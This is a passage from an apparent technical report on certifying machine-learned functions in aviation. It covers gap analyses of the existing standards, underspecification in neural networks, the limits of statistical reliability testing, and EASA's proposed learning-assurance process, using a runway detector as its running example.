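In 2019, EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its first publication was a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. The committee assessed whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems were compatible with the way developers build machine-learned functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance alone does not give adequate confidence for use in aviation.

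SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, compares machine learning with conventional software design. Engineers normally design software from their own knowledge, in a form that other people can understand and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, people can't directly understand the model's complex design, and the low-level design that the machine produces doesn't trace directly to what the function is for.

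The committee also warned that gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional checks are less likely to find. It was also concerned that developers describe learned functions with probabilities, which engineers then have to fit into a conventional safety assessment. Suppose the runway detector takes ten images a second and misses the runway in 1% of them, or 360 an hour. This meets the 99% requirement whether the misses are isolated or come in long runs. If they are isolated, the next image arrives a tenth of a second later and little harm results, but a long run could leave the aeroplane without guidance for a whole approach.

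Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace* (2024), separately analysed the standards for safety assessment, systems, software and hardware, and reached a similar view. They concluded that the standards do not apply directly, because data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and inspecting a model's internals reveals only a limited amount. The agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap is real, though many of the people involved work in the same small field. The joint committee has been drafting a standard to fill the gap, and EUROCAE now aims to publish it at the end of 2026.

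### Equal scores, different behaviour

The gap analyses are based on the text of the standards. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much the training data leave open. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training.

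In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training data and procedure were identical except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, on versions with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

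| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in scores was more than twenty times as large. A network one standard deviation above the average got about 22% right, and a network one standard deviation below got about 17%. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would do better on pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the network with the best ordinary score would have been choosing more or less at random for performance on pixelated images.

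Each network was right on about 76% of ordinary photographs, but pairs of networks gave different answers on an average of 16% of those photographs. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of the photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that again differed only in their random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Their performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. On the familiar cameras, two of the versions were nearly identical in how well the predicted probability of disease matched its actual frequency, but on the new camera they differed markedly. A runway detector could have the same problem if an airline replaced the cameras on its aircraft.

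The ImageNet images were damaged at the benchmark's highest level, and an accuracy of 20% would rule out all 50 networks for any serious use on such images. For safety, the drop in accuracy from 76% to 20% matters much more than the spread between 17% and 22%. The spread still shows how little the data had determined, since the same examples and the same procedure produced functions that behaved differently.

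Using a larger network and first training it on a much larger collection helped only partly. This network classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

Developers could partly settle how the network handles pixelated images by adding some to the training data. But they would have to think of pixelation first, just as whoever wrote the requirements for the gear warning had to think of jammed flaps. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the application needs that ordinary test scores don't guarantee. Four years later, Luettig and colleagues still listed generalisation, sufficient verification and the control of unintended behaviour as open research questions for aviation.

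The experiment implies that a certification authority should approve a particular set of weights rather than a training recipe. If the maker ran the same recipe again, the new weights might pass the same acceptance test but behave differently in snow.

### What the standards are for

Another way to deal with the gap is to ask what tracing and coverage are meant to achieve, and then look for other evidence of the same thing. The FAA sponsored a workshop in December 2015 that began this work. It led to three "overarching properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains:

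- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what regulators, safety assessors and others with a say in the design need it to do.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record specifies under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that would compromise the safety assessment.

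For the gear warning, validating the requirements supports intent, and the four tests support correctness. Tracing and coverage support innocuity because they reveal the muting line so that engineers can examine it. Holloway includes innocuity because a maker may reuse a component that does more than the new product needs, and because decisions made during development can introduce further requirements. He also acknowledges that the sufficiency of the three properties for approval is an assumption that has not yet been conclusively demonstrated.

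The properties do not prescribe a technique, so they allow new kinds of evidence about a neural network. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that they are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until they are refined. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, and list case studies on drones, software tools and learned functions. The case studies show that engineers can organise evidence around the properties, but not that an authority would approve the result.

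The properties seem good at revealing gaps. Luettig and colleagues applied them to a neural-network system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft's computers. The system's development had followed the process that EASA proposes for machine learning, and the system had achieved key certification objectives. When they argued that it had the three properties, they still found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt an argument.

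Innocuity is the hardest property to show for the runway detector. It concerns parts of the implementation that the record does not require. Engineers can point to such a part in the gear warning, the muting line. No group of weights in the detector is clearly surplus, because the same weights that find runways also determine how the network responds to a snow-covered road. Innocuity would therefore have to cover responses instead of parts. The developers would have to show that every response nobody asked for is harmless, but they do not know what those responses are.

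The difficulty remains however developers define the intended behaviour. If the record requires the detector to find every runway, missing one in snow is a failure of correctness, and developers need evidence about snow to rule it out. If the record covers only the conditions in the training data, and those don't include snow, the detector's response to snow becomes a question of innocuity, which requires the same evidence.

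The objection is weaker where a wrong output can do little harm. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply. Its developers could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative, but they established innocuity. For such a function, engineers may be able to show that even the worst output would not endanger the aircraft, without knowing when that output would occur. They could not make the same argument for a runway detector whose output steers the aircraft, unless something else on board would catch a wrong position in time.

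## How much can testing prove about a partly specified function?

Developers may be unable to list the unwanted responses of a runway detector, but they can estimate how often these occur by running the detector on a random sample of the conditions it will meet in service and counting the errors. Such statistical testing is attractive for a partly specified function because developers don't need to know beforehand which conditions cause errors. A random sample contains those conditions about as often as real operation does. However, the number of trials needed grows as the permitted failure rate shrinks, and soon becomes impractical.

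### Passing every trial

Suppose a function fails with probability p on each demand, meaning each occasion on which it has to act. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. The function passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly choose n so that a function with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

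(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If the function passes all n trials, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
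| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

Testing the first claim is practical for many functions. The second claim matches the FAA's figure for how often a stick pusher may be unavailable. Testing it would take 30,000 stalls, which would be feasible only in a simulator. The third is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. One aeroplane flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to support it, and a fleet of 1,000 about 340 years.

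The 95% means that a function with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that this particular function has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

If the function fails once during the test, the testers can still support the claim, but they need about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p. They must also keep the function unchanged, because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Retraining a neural network produces a new version.

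### Why the strictest figures are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 made the standard case against proving very high reliability by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined several ways to shorten the test.

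One way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a month, because a computer can process centuries of those inputs in days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second and uses much of its computer's capacity to process them, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

Testers can also extrapolate by fixing faults one after another, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. On the fitted line, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because they cause failures less often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood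 and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The third is redundancy. If three teams write separate programs and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two programs are wrong at once. If each program fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run and the failures are independent, the system would fail about three times in 10¹² runs. Testers could check the 10⁻⁶ fairly easily, but not the independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent failures would coincide about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true figure were once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times worse, a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. Knight and Leveson's experiment is good evidence against independence at lower reliabilities. They ran 27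 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how confident a tester can be that a program will keep running without failure. If the program has already run for t hours without failing and the tester has no other information, they calculate an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the tester must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure.

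Other information helps only if it is already very strong. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, a tester has seen 1,000 failure-free hours and wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million more without failing. The tester must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so nearly all the confidence came from earlier information. A good development record could supply some of it, but they find such a record weaker than it looks. By their formula, a team whose method had succeeded in all eight of its projects should give the ninth a (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, chance of success, far below the near certainty needed for a catastrophic failure condition.

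They consider the 10⁻⁹ target reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. But they object that regulators set this target and then certify software on evidence of good practice, which can't show that the software meets it. They prefer designs that need less reliability from any one program, and cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that didn't let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

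In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, although readers have sometimes taken the two papers to set one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and a few lines of code in a reactor shutdown system may justify a stronger claim than an air traffic control network. This correction is fair, but testing still falls short by several orders of magnitude for a flight function that works continuously and could cause a catastrophe by itself.

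### Adding what the assessor already knows

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine test results with earlier evidence. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises the probability of the rates that best predict the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that choosing a curve for the prior because it is mathematically convenient adds assumptions the assessor can't justify. When testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on those assumptions.

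In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor avoids this by stating only the part of the prior that evidence supports. Many priors fit such a partial statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose an assessor wants to show that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands. From design reviews and simulation, the assessor is 90% confident that it does much better, failing at most once in 10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁴, the worst rate it allows. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻³, where the function is unacceptable but most likely to get through the test. After n demands without a failure:

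confidence = 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after 830 demands, compared with 3,000 for the classical test. The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, but Zhao and colleagues compare them because people make the same decisions with both. The saving depends on the starting point:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
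| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs more demands than the classical test, and one who starts at 95% needs no test. Between these starting points, the method saves a useful fraction of the testing, but not several orders of magnitude. If every rate in the example were a million times smaller and testing were measured in hours instead of demands, the 830 demands would become 830 million hours.

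The assessor also needs good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues, who apply the method to self-driving cars, suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini also point to the chance that a conventional program has no faults and so would never fail. That argument is hard to make for a runway detector because its developers expect it to get some images wrong.

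Under this method, a failure during the test can greatly increase the number of demands needed. Suppose the assessor in the example also believes that no such function could fail less often than once in a million demands. After one failure, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at that lowest rate instead. A failure would be very unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence for the unacceptable rate. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor would then need about 7,660 demands instead of 830.

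Recent work has made the method more general and exposed more ways to misuse it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the case where an assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and gives a probability for each. In its example, an assessor whose complete prior treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. Keeping only three ranges from that prior raises the requirement to 46,861. The tenfold gap is partly due to the example's prior, which gives only one chance in 10,000 that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴. An assessor with better evidence would start from a much more favourable prior.

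They also found that a single failure can make a claim permanently impossible to support. In the worst case, all the probability assigned to the lowest range of failure rates belongs to perfect software, which the failure rules out. Testing can then support no claim better than the upper end of the next range. In their example, if that upper end is above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no number of later successful tests would restore the 99%. The remedy is to gather better evidence about the lower failure rates before testing begins.

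All these calculations treat the trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes that assumption and shows that when the earlier evidence is weak, a conservative assessor may have to become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. The assessor can't rule out that the system is not quite good enough and that its successes tend to follow one another, which could also produce a long run without failures.

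*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the quality of the records. Its example is a component in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, the component intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish needless braking from a possible collision. The paper shows that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. This is a practical problem because many companies collect their data for another purpose and can't go back for the missing detail.

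### Measuring an error rate

A runway detector will make some errors in any large test, so its developers need to estimate its error rate. They measure the rate on a sample and ask how far the true rate could be from it. This is a question about generalisation, which is how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. EASA has proposed a separate objective for generalisation.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for one fixed model and n independent test samples:

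probability that the measured and true error rates differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a tolerance ε of 0.01 and a 5% chance of being wrong, the number of samples is:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

If the detector gets 2% of 18,400 images wrong, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%. They don't need to know how the network works or which images are difficult.

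Because Hoeffding's inequality is so general, it requires a large sample, especially when errors are rare. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images. If the developers want to confirm an error rate below 1% and expect to measure about 0.5%, they need a tolerance of 0.005, for which the inequality requires about 74,000 images. A calculation with exact binomial probabilities, which accounts for the rarity of errors, would require only about 1,200 images with six errors among them. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that Hoeffding's figure is a pessimistic worst case and that other methods can reduce it.

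The model must be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Suppose developers train 50 networks that differ only in their random starting values, as D'Amour and colleagues did, and keep the one with the best test score. Some of that score will be luck. To allow for this, all 50 measured rates need to be within the tolerance at once. The simplest method is to add up the 50 chances of being wrong, which is called a union bound. The 2 in the formula becomes 2 × 50, and the required sample grows to about 38,000 images.

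Training makes the same kind of choice among far more options. A network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, could take any of 2^8,000,000 forms, and training picks one because it does well on the training images. A bound that covered every form would need about 28 billion images for the same tolerance. It would also be much too conservative, since training could never reach most of those forms and many of them behave almost identically. More refined bounds partly account for this but still have to cover more than one model. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping a separate set of test images, using it once, and applying the formula for a single fixed model.

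### From missed images to missed signs

A safety assessment limits how often a hazard may occur per flight or per hour, so an error rate per image has to be converted before it can be compared with that limit. Butler and Finelli's target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. If a single wrong output could cause the failure, a system processing ten inputs a second would meet that target only if the failure probability per input were no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that combines several images before it acts can tolerate a much higher error rate per image.

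Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to make the conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A camera films the view ahead and a neural network looks for the sign. The calculation starts from the hazard and works down to the network:

1. A missing alert is a minor failure condition, because the pilots are also looking out for signs. The safety assessment allots a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the system misses.
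2. An average flight passes two such signs, so the system may miss any one sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. The network examines 12 images as the aeroplane approaches. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it misses the sign if the network misses seven or more.
4. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the chance of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12.

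The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value the system misses one sign in about 20,000, even though the network misses one image in ten. With two signs in a four-hour flight, this comes to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs per flight hour. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

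The conversion improves on choosing a round number such as 99% accuracy, because it gives a reason for each requirement on the network. But nearly all the improvement from one in ten to one in 20,000 comes from assuming that the misses are independent. On the same assumption, a network that missed 2% of images would miss a sign with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Developers could confirm a 2% miss rate with a few thousand images, and would then appear to have shown the reliability that Butler and Finelli considered impossible to show. The objection to assuming that redundant programs fail independently also applies to the 12 images.

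Successive images are not independent, because the camera takes them within a few seconds, of the same sign in the same light. Suppose that one sign in 100 is so dirty that the network misses it in 90% of images, and that the network misses 9.2% of images of the other signs. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement. But the system almost always fails to confirm a dirty sign, so it misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

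Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but replies that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements. Testers must still check the finished system against all the requirements on realistic, correlated data, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. This defence is sound if they carry out that check, because the dirty signs show that meeting the requirement per image isn't enough. By the zero-failure rule, checking the limit per sign would take about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss. A fleet of aircraft with cameras could record that much taxiing.

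Correlation between images also weakens the evidence they provide. For the network alone, Pai calculates a minimum of 26,393 independent test images, using a tolerance of 0.012 and a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Testers could collect that many by taking 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches. But if the network tends to succeed or fail on all the images from an approach together, they provide little more evidence than 2,200 independent images would. Salako and Muhammad recommend counting each decision by a component as one trial, instead of each reading from a camera or other sensor. Even then, they regard the trials as only approximately independent.

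### Samples that match operation

A random sample is useful only if it comes from the conditions in which the function will be used. Suppose a runway detector gets 0.1% of clear images wrong and 20% of snowy ones. If 1% of the test images show snow, the measured error rate is about 0.3%. At an airport where it snows on 30% of winter approaches, the winter error rate is about 6%, twenty times higher. No statistical formula applied to the test results would reveal this problem, because testing more images with the same mix only makes the 0.3% estimate more precise.

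Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

Developers of a learned function begin with its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. To make a statistical claim, testers also need to know how common each condition is. They can then photograph as many snowy runways as clear ones, measure the error rate for each, and weight the two rates by how often each condition occurs. This gives much better information about snow than collecting images in proportion to those frequencies, and lets an airline recalculate the overall error rate for its own routes. But weighting works only for conditions that somebody has identified. Other conditions enter the test only by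 chance, through sampling from real operation, and one that affects one flight in 100,000 will probably be absent from a sample of 3,000.

Conditions may also change after the test. Pai warns that the miss rate can drift as the camera's images become different from those in the sample, so the claim holds only while conditions stay stable.

### Deciding which outputs are wrong

Testers can count errors only if they know the right answers. For a runway detector, people supply those answers and can make mistakes. If the checkers notice only half of the detector's errors, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper limit on the error rate that is twice the calculated one. The testers then need 6,000 trials with no recorded failures, instead of 3,000, to claim an error rate of at most 10⁻³.

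Random mistakes are easier to allow for than shared ones. If the people who marked the training images consistently mistook a certain kind of taxiway for a runway, the network will learn to do the same. If those people also mark the test images, they will score its errors as correct, and a larger test would only add more of these errors. The runway's surveyed position, combined with the aeroplane's position from satellite navigation, would provide an independent check, although it would have errors of its own.

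A function that acts is even harder to judge. When a car's safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and sometimes must model how other drivers would have responded. The result depends on the model, so two competent analysts could count different numbers of failures in the same drive. Salako and Muhammad's statistical method assumes the analysts' verdicts are correct.

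Simulation can supply many more trials, and the right answer is known for each one because the simulator placed the runway in the scene. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. They added that the doubt is then about the equipment that runs the test and the program that checks the outputs. A billion simulated landings without a recorded failure could mean that the detector is excellent, or that the simulator never produces the kind of wet runway that makes the detector fail, and another billion landings in the same simulator would not show which is true.

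## What evidence do aviation regulators propose to accept for machine learning?

Statistical tests can estimate how often a runway detector is wrong in the conditions its developers sampled, but they can't show that the developers sampled the right conditions or labelled the images correctly. EASA therefore proposes to examine how a learned function was made as well as how it performs. It calls this learning assurance and intends it to extend the development assurance already required for conventional software.

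EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, lists numbered objectives and, for many of them, "anticipated" means of compliance. A maker can use it to prepare for approval until there are rules, though EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance. The levels in the title describe the human role and are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, the system assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.

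### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side and verify the product against them up the right. EASA keeps this V for the system as a whole and extends it to a W for the learned part. Roughly, the first V of the W ends with a trained and tested model, and in the second, engineers put that model on the aircraft's computer and test it again.

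| Step | Main evidence | Gap it fills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended function | Requirements for the learned component, linked to the safety assessment | The weights do not reveal what the component is for |
| Operational design domain | A range for each operating condition, reviewed by specialists | A percentage score means little without stated conditions |
| Data requirements | Records of origin, labelling, coverage and independence | Nobody has written detailed requirements for the function |
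| Training | Design choices and acceptance levels set beforehand, with training records | Many different models could fit the same data |
| Model verification | Results on unseen, disturbed and adverse inputs | Structural coverage says little about a neural network |
| Implementation | A description of the final model and the effect of any change made to it | The installed model may differ from the tested one |
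| Verification on the target hardware | Tests repeated on the installed model | The aircraft's computer may calculate differently |

The requirements in the first row apply to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, a package containing the trained model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For the runway detector, the package takes in camera images and outputs a runway position. Engineers can write requirements for accuracy, reliability and interfaces at that boundary without mentioning pixels. EASA also wants requirements for the constituent to record data and detect inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

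### How developers write an operational design domain

EASA uses two nested descriptions of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain covers the learned component inside it. For the runway detector, they might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Whole system | Learned detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the runway | 0.5 to 5 km | 1 to 3 km |
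| Light | Day and night | Sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 1.5 km | At least 5 km, or 8 km when more than 2 km from the runway |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet or snow-covered | Dry or wet |
| Image blur from vibration | Not specified | Up to 2 pixels |

In the visibility row, the range depends on another condition, which EASA allows. The blur row has no counterpart for the whole system because blur matters only to a component that works from images. The detector's range may occasionally be wider than the whole system's, if training on extra conditions makes the model better at handling the ones that matter.

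The detector's ranges are mostly narrower, though. EASA lets developers restrict them to the area where the model meets its requirements, and suggests that they could stop refining the domain once it does. This seems reasonable as long as something else, such as the pilot or a radio landing aid, does the job at night and in snow. But developers can exclude only the conditions where they have noticed that the model performs poorly. And excluding snow helps only if the aircraft can detect snow on the runway, which is harder than measuring distance.

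Specialists in the system must check whether the list of conditions is correct and complete. This check depends on their foresight, just as the requirements for the landing gear warning depended on foresight. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives but gives little guidance on how to derive the domain or which tools to use.

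EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on its opening chapters, reports that EASA calls the two domains a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. They are a weak proxy, because tracing lets a reviewer ask why a line of code exists, while the domains only let the reviewer establish that the detector was supposed to work in the conditions it met. That is useful after an incident, but it does not make the detector's answer more likely to be right.

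### Data in place of detailed requirements

Once the domain is settled, developers write requirements for the data. EASA asks that these requirements address relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy and protection against corruption, among other things. The two hardest requirements are completeness, which means the data cover every part of the domain, and representativeness, which means they follow the right distribution of conditions.

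One method EASA suggests for assessing completeness is to divide each condition into bands and count the examples in every combination. If the detector's five conditions have 4, 5, 4, 2 and 3 bands, there are 480 combinations, and 50 images of each makes 24,000, which a determined company could collect. If the developers add five more conditions with four bands each (the aeroplane's height, bank angle and sideways offset, the width of the runway and the state of its paint), there are 491,520 combinations, which need about 25 million images. The developers therefore have to choose which conditions to combine, and EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes expert judgement case by case.

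Data can fill every cell of the grid and still be unrepresentative. All 50 images of a wet runway in low sun might come from one airport, with the same hangar in the background. EASA acknowledges that nobody can specify every background an image might have. For images, it mentions another approach, which uses a separate program to estimate the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. The developers check that this probability is high for data that do belong and low for data that don't. The program can compare features nobody has named, but somebody still has to supply examples of data that don't belong.

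EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative, but these requirements can also conflict, because a dataset with equal numbers of examples for every combination overrepresents the rare ones. A developer could meet both by covering every combination and then weighting the results by how common each one is, if those frequencies are known. EASA names the lack of reliable information about such distributions as one of the main difficulties.

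Developers divide the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set for the final check. For safety-related functions, EASA says the test set should have no data point in common with the other two. Read literally, this is too weak for video. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points, but training on one is almost the same as training on both. Keeping all the images from an approach in the same set would avoid this problem. Keeping all the images from an airport in the same set would be better still, because it would test the detector on runways that were not in its training data.

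EASA prefers test data from real operation, supplemented by artificial data for cases that are hard to collect. It makes an exception when a network imitates an existing, accurate model, in which case that model can generate the whole test set.

### Fixing the criteria before training

Before training starts, developers must write down the kind of model, the training method, the starting values and the levels of performance they will accept. They must also confirm that the function cannot keep learning in service, which EASA does not currently accept. Writing down the acceptance levels first prevents a team from deciding that 97% is enough only after seeing that the detector finds 97% of runways.

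Another objective applies if the maker wants to count anything done on the training computers as evidence. The maker must then state what credit it seeks and qualify those computers and their software accordingly. Training software is often free, widely used and not written with aircraft in mind, so qualifying it could take substantial work.

Under Objective LM-04, the most ambitious, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. A developer whose detector got 1% of the training images wrong might claim, with 99% probability, that its error rate in operation is within half a percentage point of that. Without such a figure, good performance in training could mean only that the network had memorised the images.

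EASA admits that bounds based on a model's complexity are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks. For now, applicants can instead use a bound that depends on a large separate test set. But under a later objective, LM-14, developers verify the LM-04 bound on the test set. If the bound came from that same test set, verifying it adds almost nothing. A reviewer would then want either a second test set or a plain statement that the two objectives rest on the same evidence.

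### Testing the trained model

Developers first measure the model's performance on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment. If the result isn't good enough, they may collect more data or change the training. EASA warns that this can spoil the test set, since the developers have used its results to improve the model, and that they may need a new test set. A team that uses a fresh set of 18,400 images each time and succeeds on its third attempt will have needed 55,200 test images in total.

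Several other tests look for behaviour that an average score conceals:

- **Stability of training:** developers alter the training data slightly, or change the random starting values, and find out how much the resulting model changes.
- **Stability of the model:** they disturb the inputs, for instance with sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain and at its edges.
- **Robustness:** they try adverse conditions such as fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs that somebody has deliberately constructed to cause errors.

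These tests need to be combined, because D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs and differed clearly only on damaged ones. An applicant who checks the stability of training only on ordinary test images could therefore meet the wording of the objective but miss what it is meant to find. EASA doesn't specify this combination, but an authority could reasonably ask for it.

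EASA also recommends deriving tests from the requirements and doing an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. This part of the process is the most similar to conventional software verification.

There is still no agreed way to meet many of the objectives. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to identify concrete means of compliance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, which studied data completeness, generalisation and robustness. The concept paper came out before the project's final report and repeatedly defers to that report.

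### Moving the model onto the aircraft

The computer on an aircraft is usually less powerful than the ones used for training, so developers often simplify a network before they install it. They may remove weights that make little difference (pruning) or store weights with fewer digits (quantisation). EASA requires them to document each change and assess its effect.

Small changes in confidence matter near a decision threshold. Suppose the detector reports a runway when its confidence is at least 0.5. An image that scored 0.503 on the training computer might score 0.498 after quantisation, so the detector would no longer report the runway. Average accuracy might hardly change, because other images could cross the threshold in the opposite direction. Comparing the two versions image by image would reveal both kinds of change.

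After training, developers write a description of the final model, and engineers use it to implement the model. The engineers then verify the installed version on the test set again. From there the conventional process resumes, and they check the learned component, together with its camera, displays and other equipment, against the system's requirements. This last part of the W is the most familiar to an authority and probably the least controversial.

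### When nobody can explain the model

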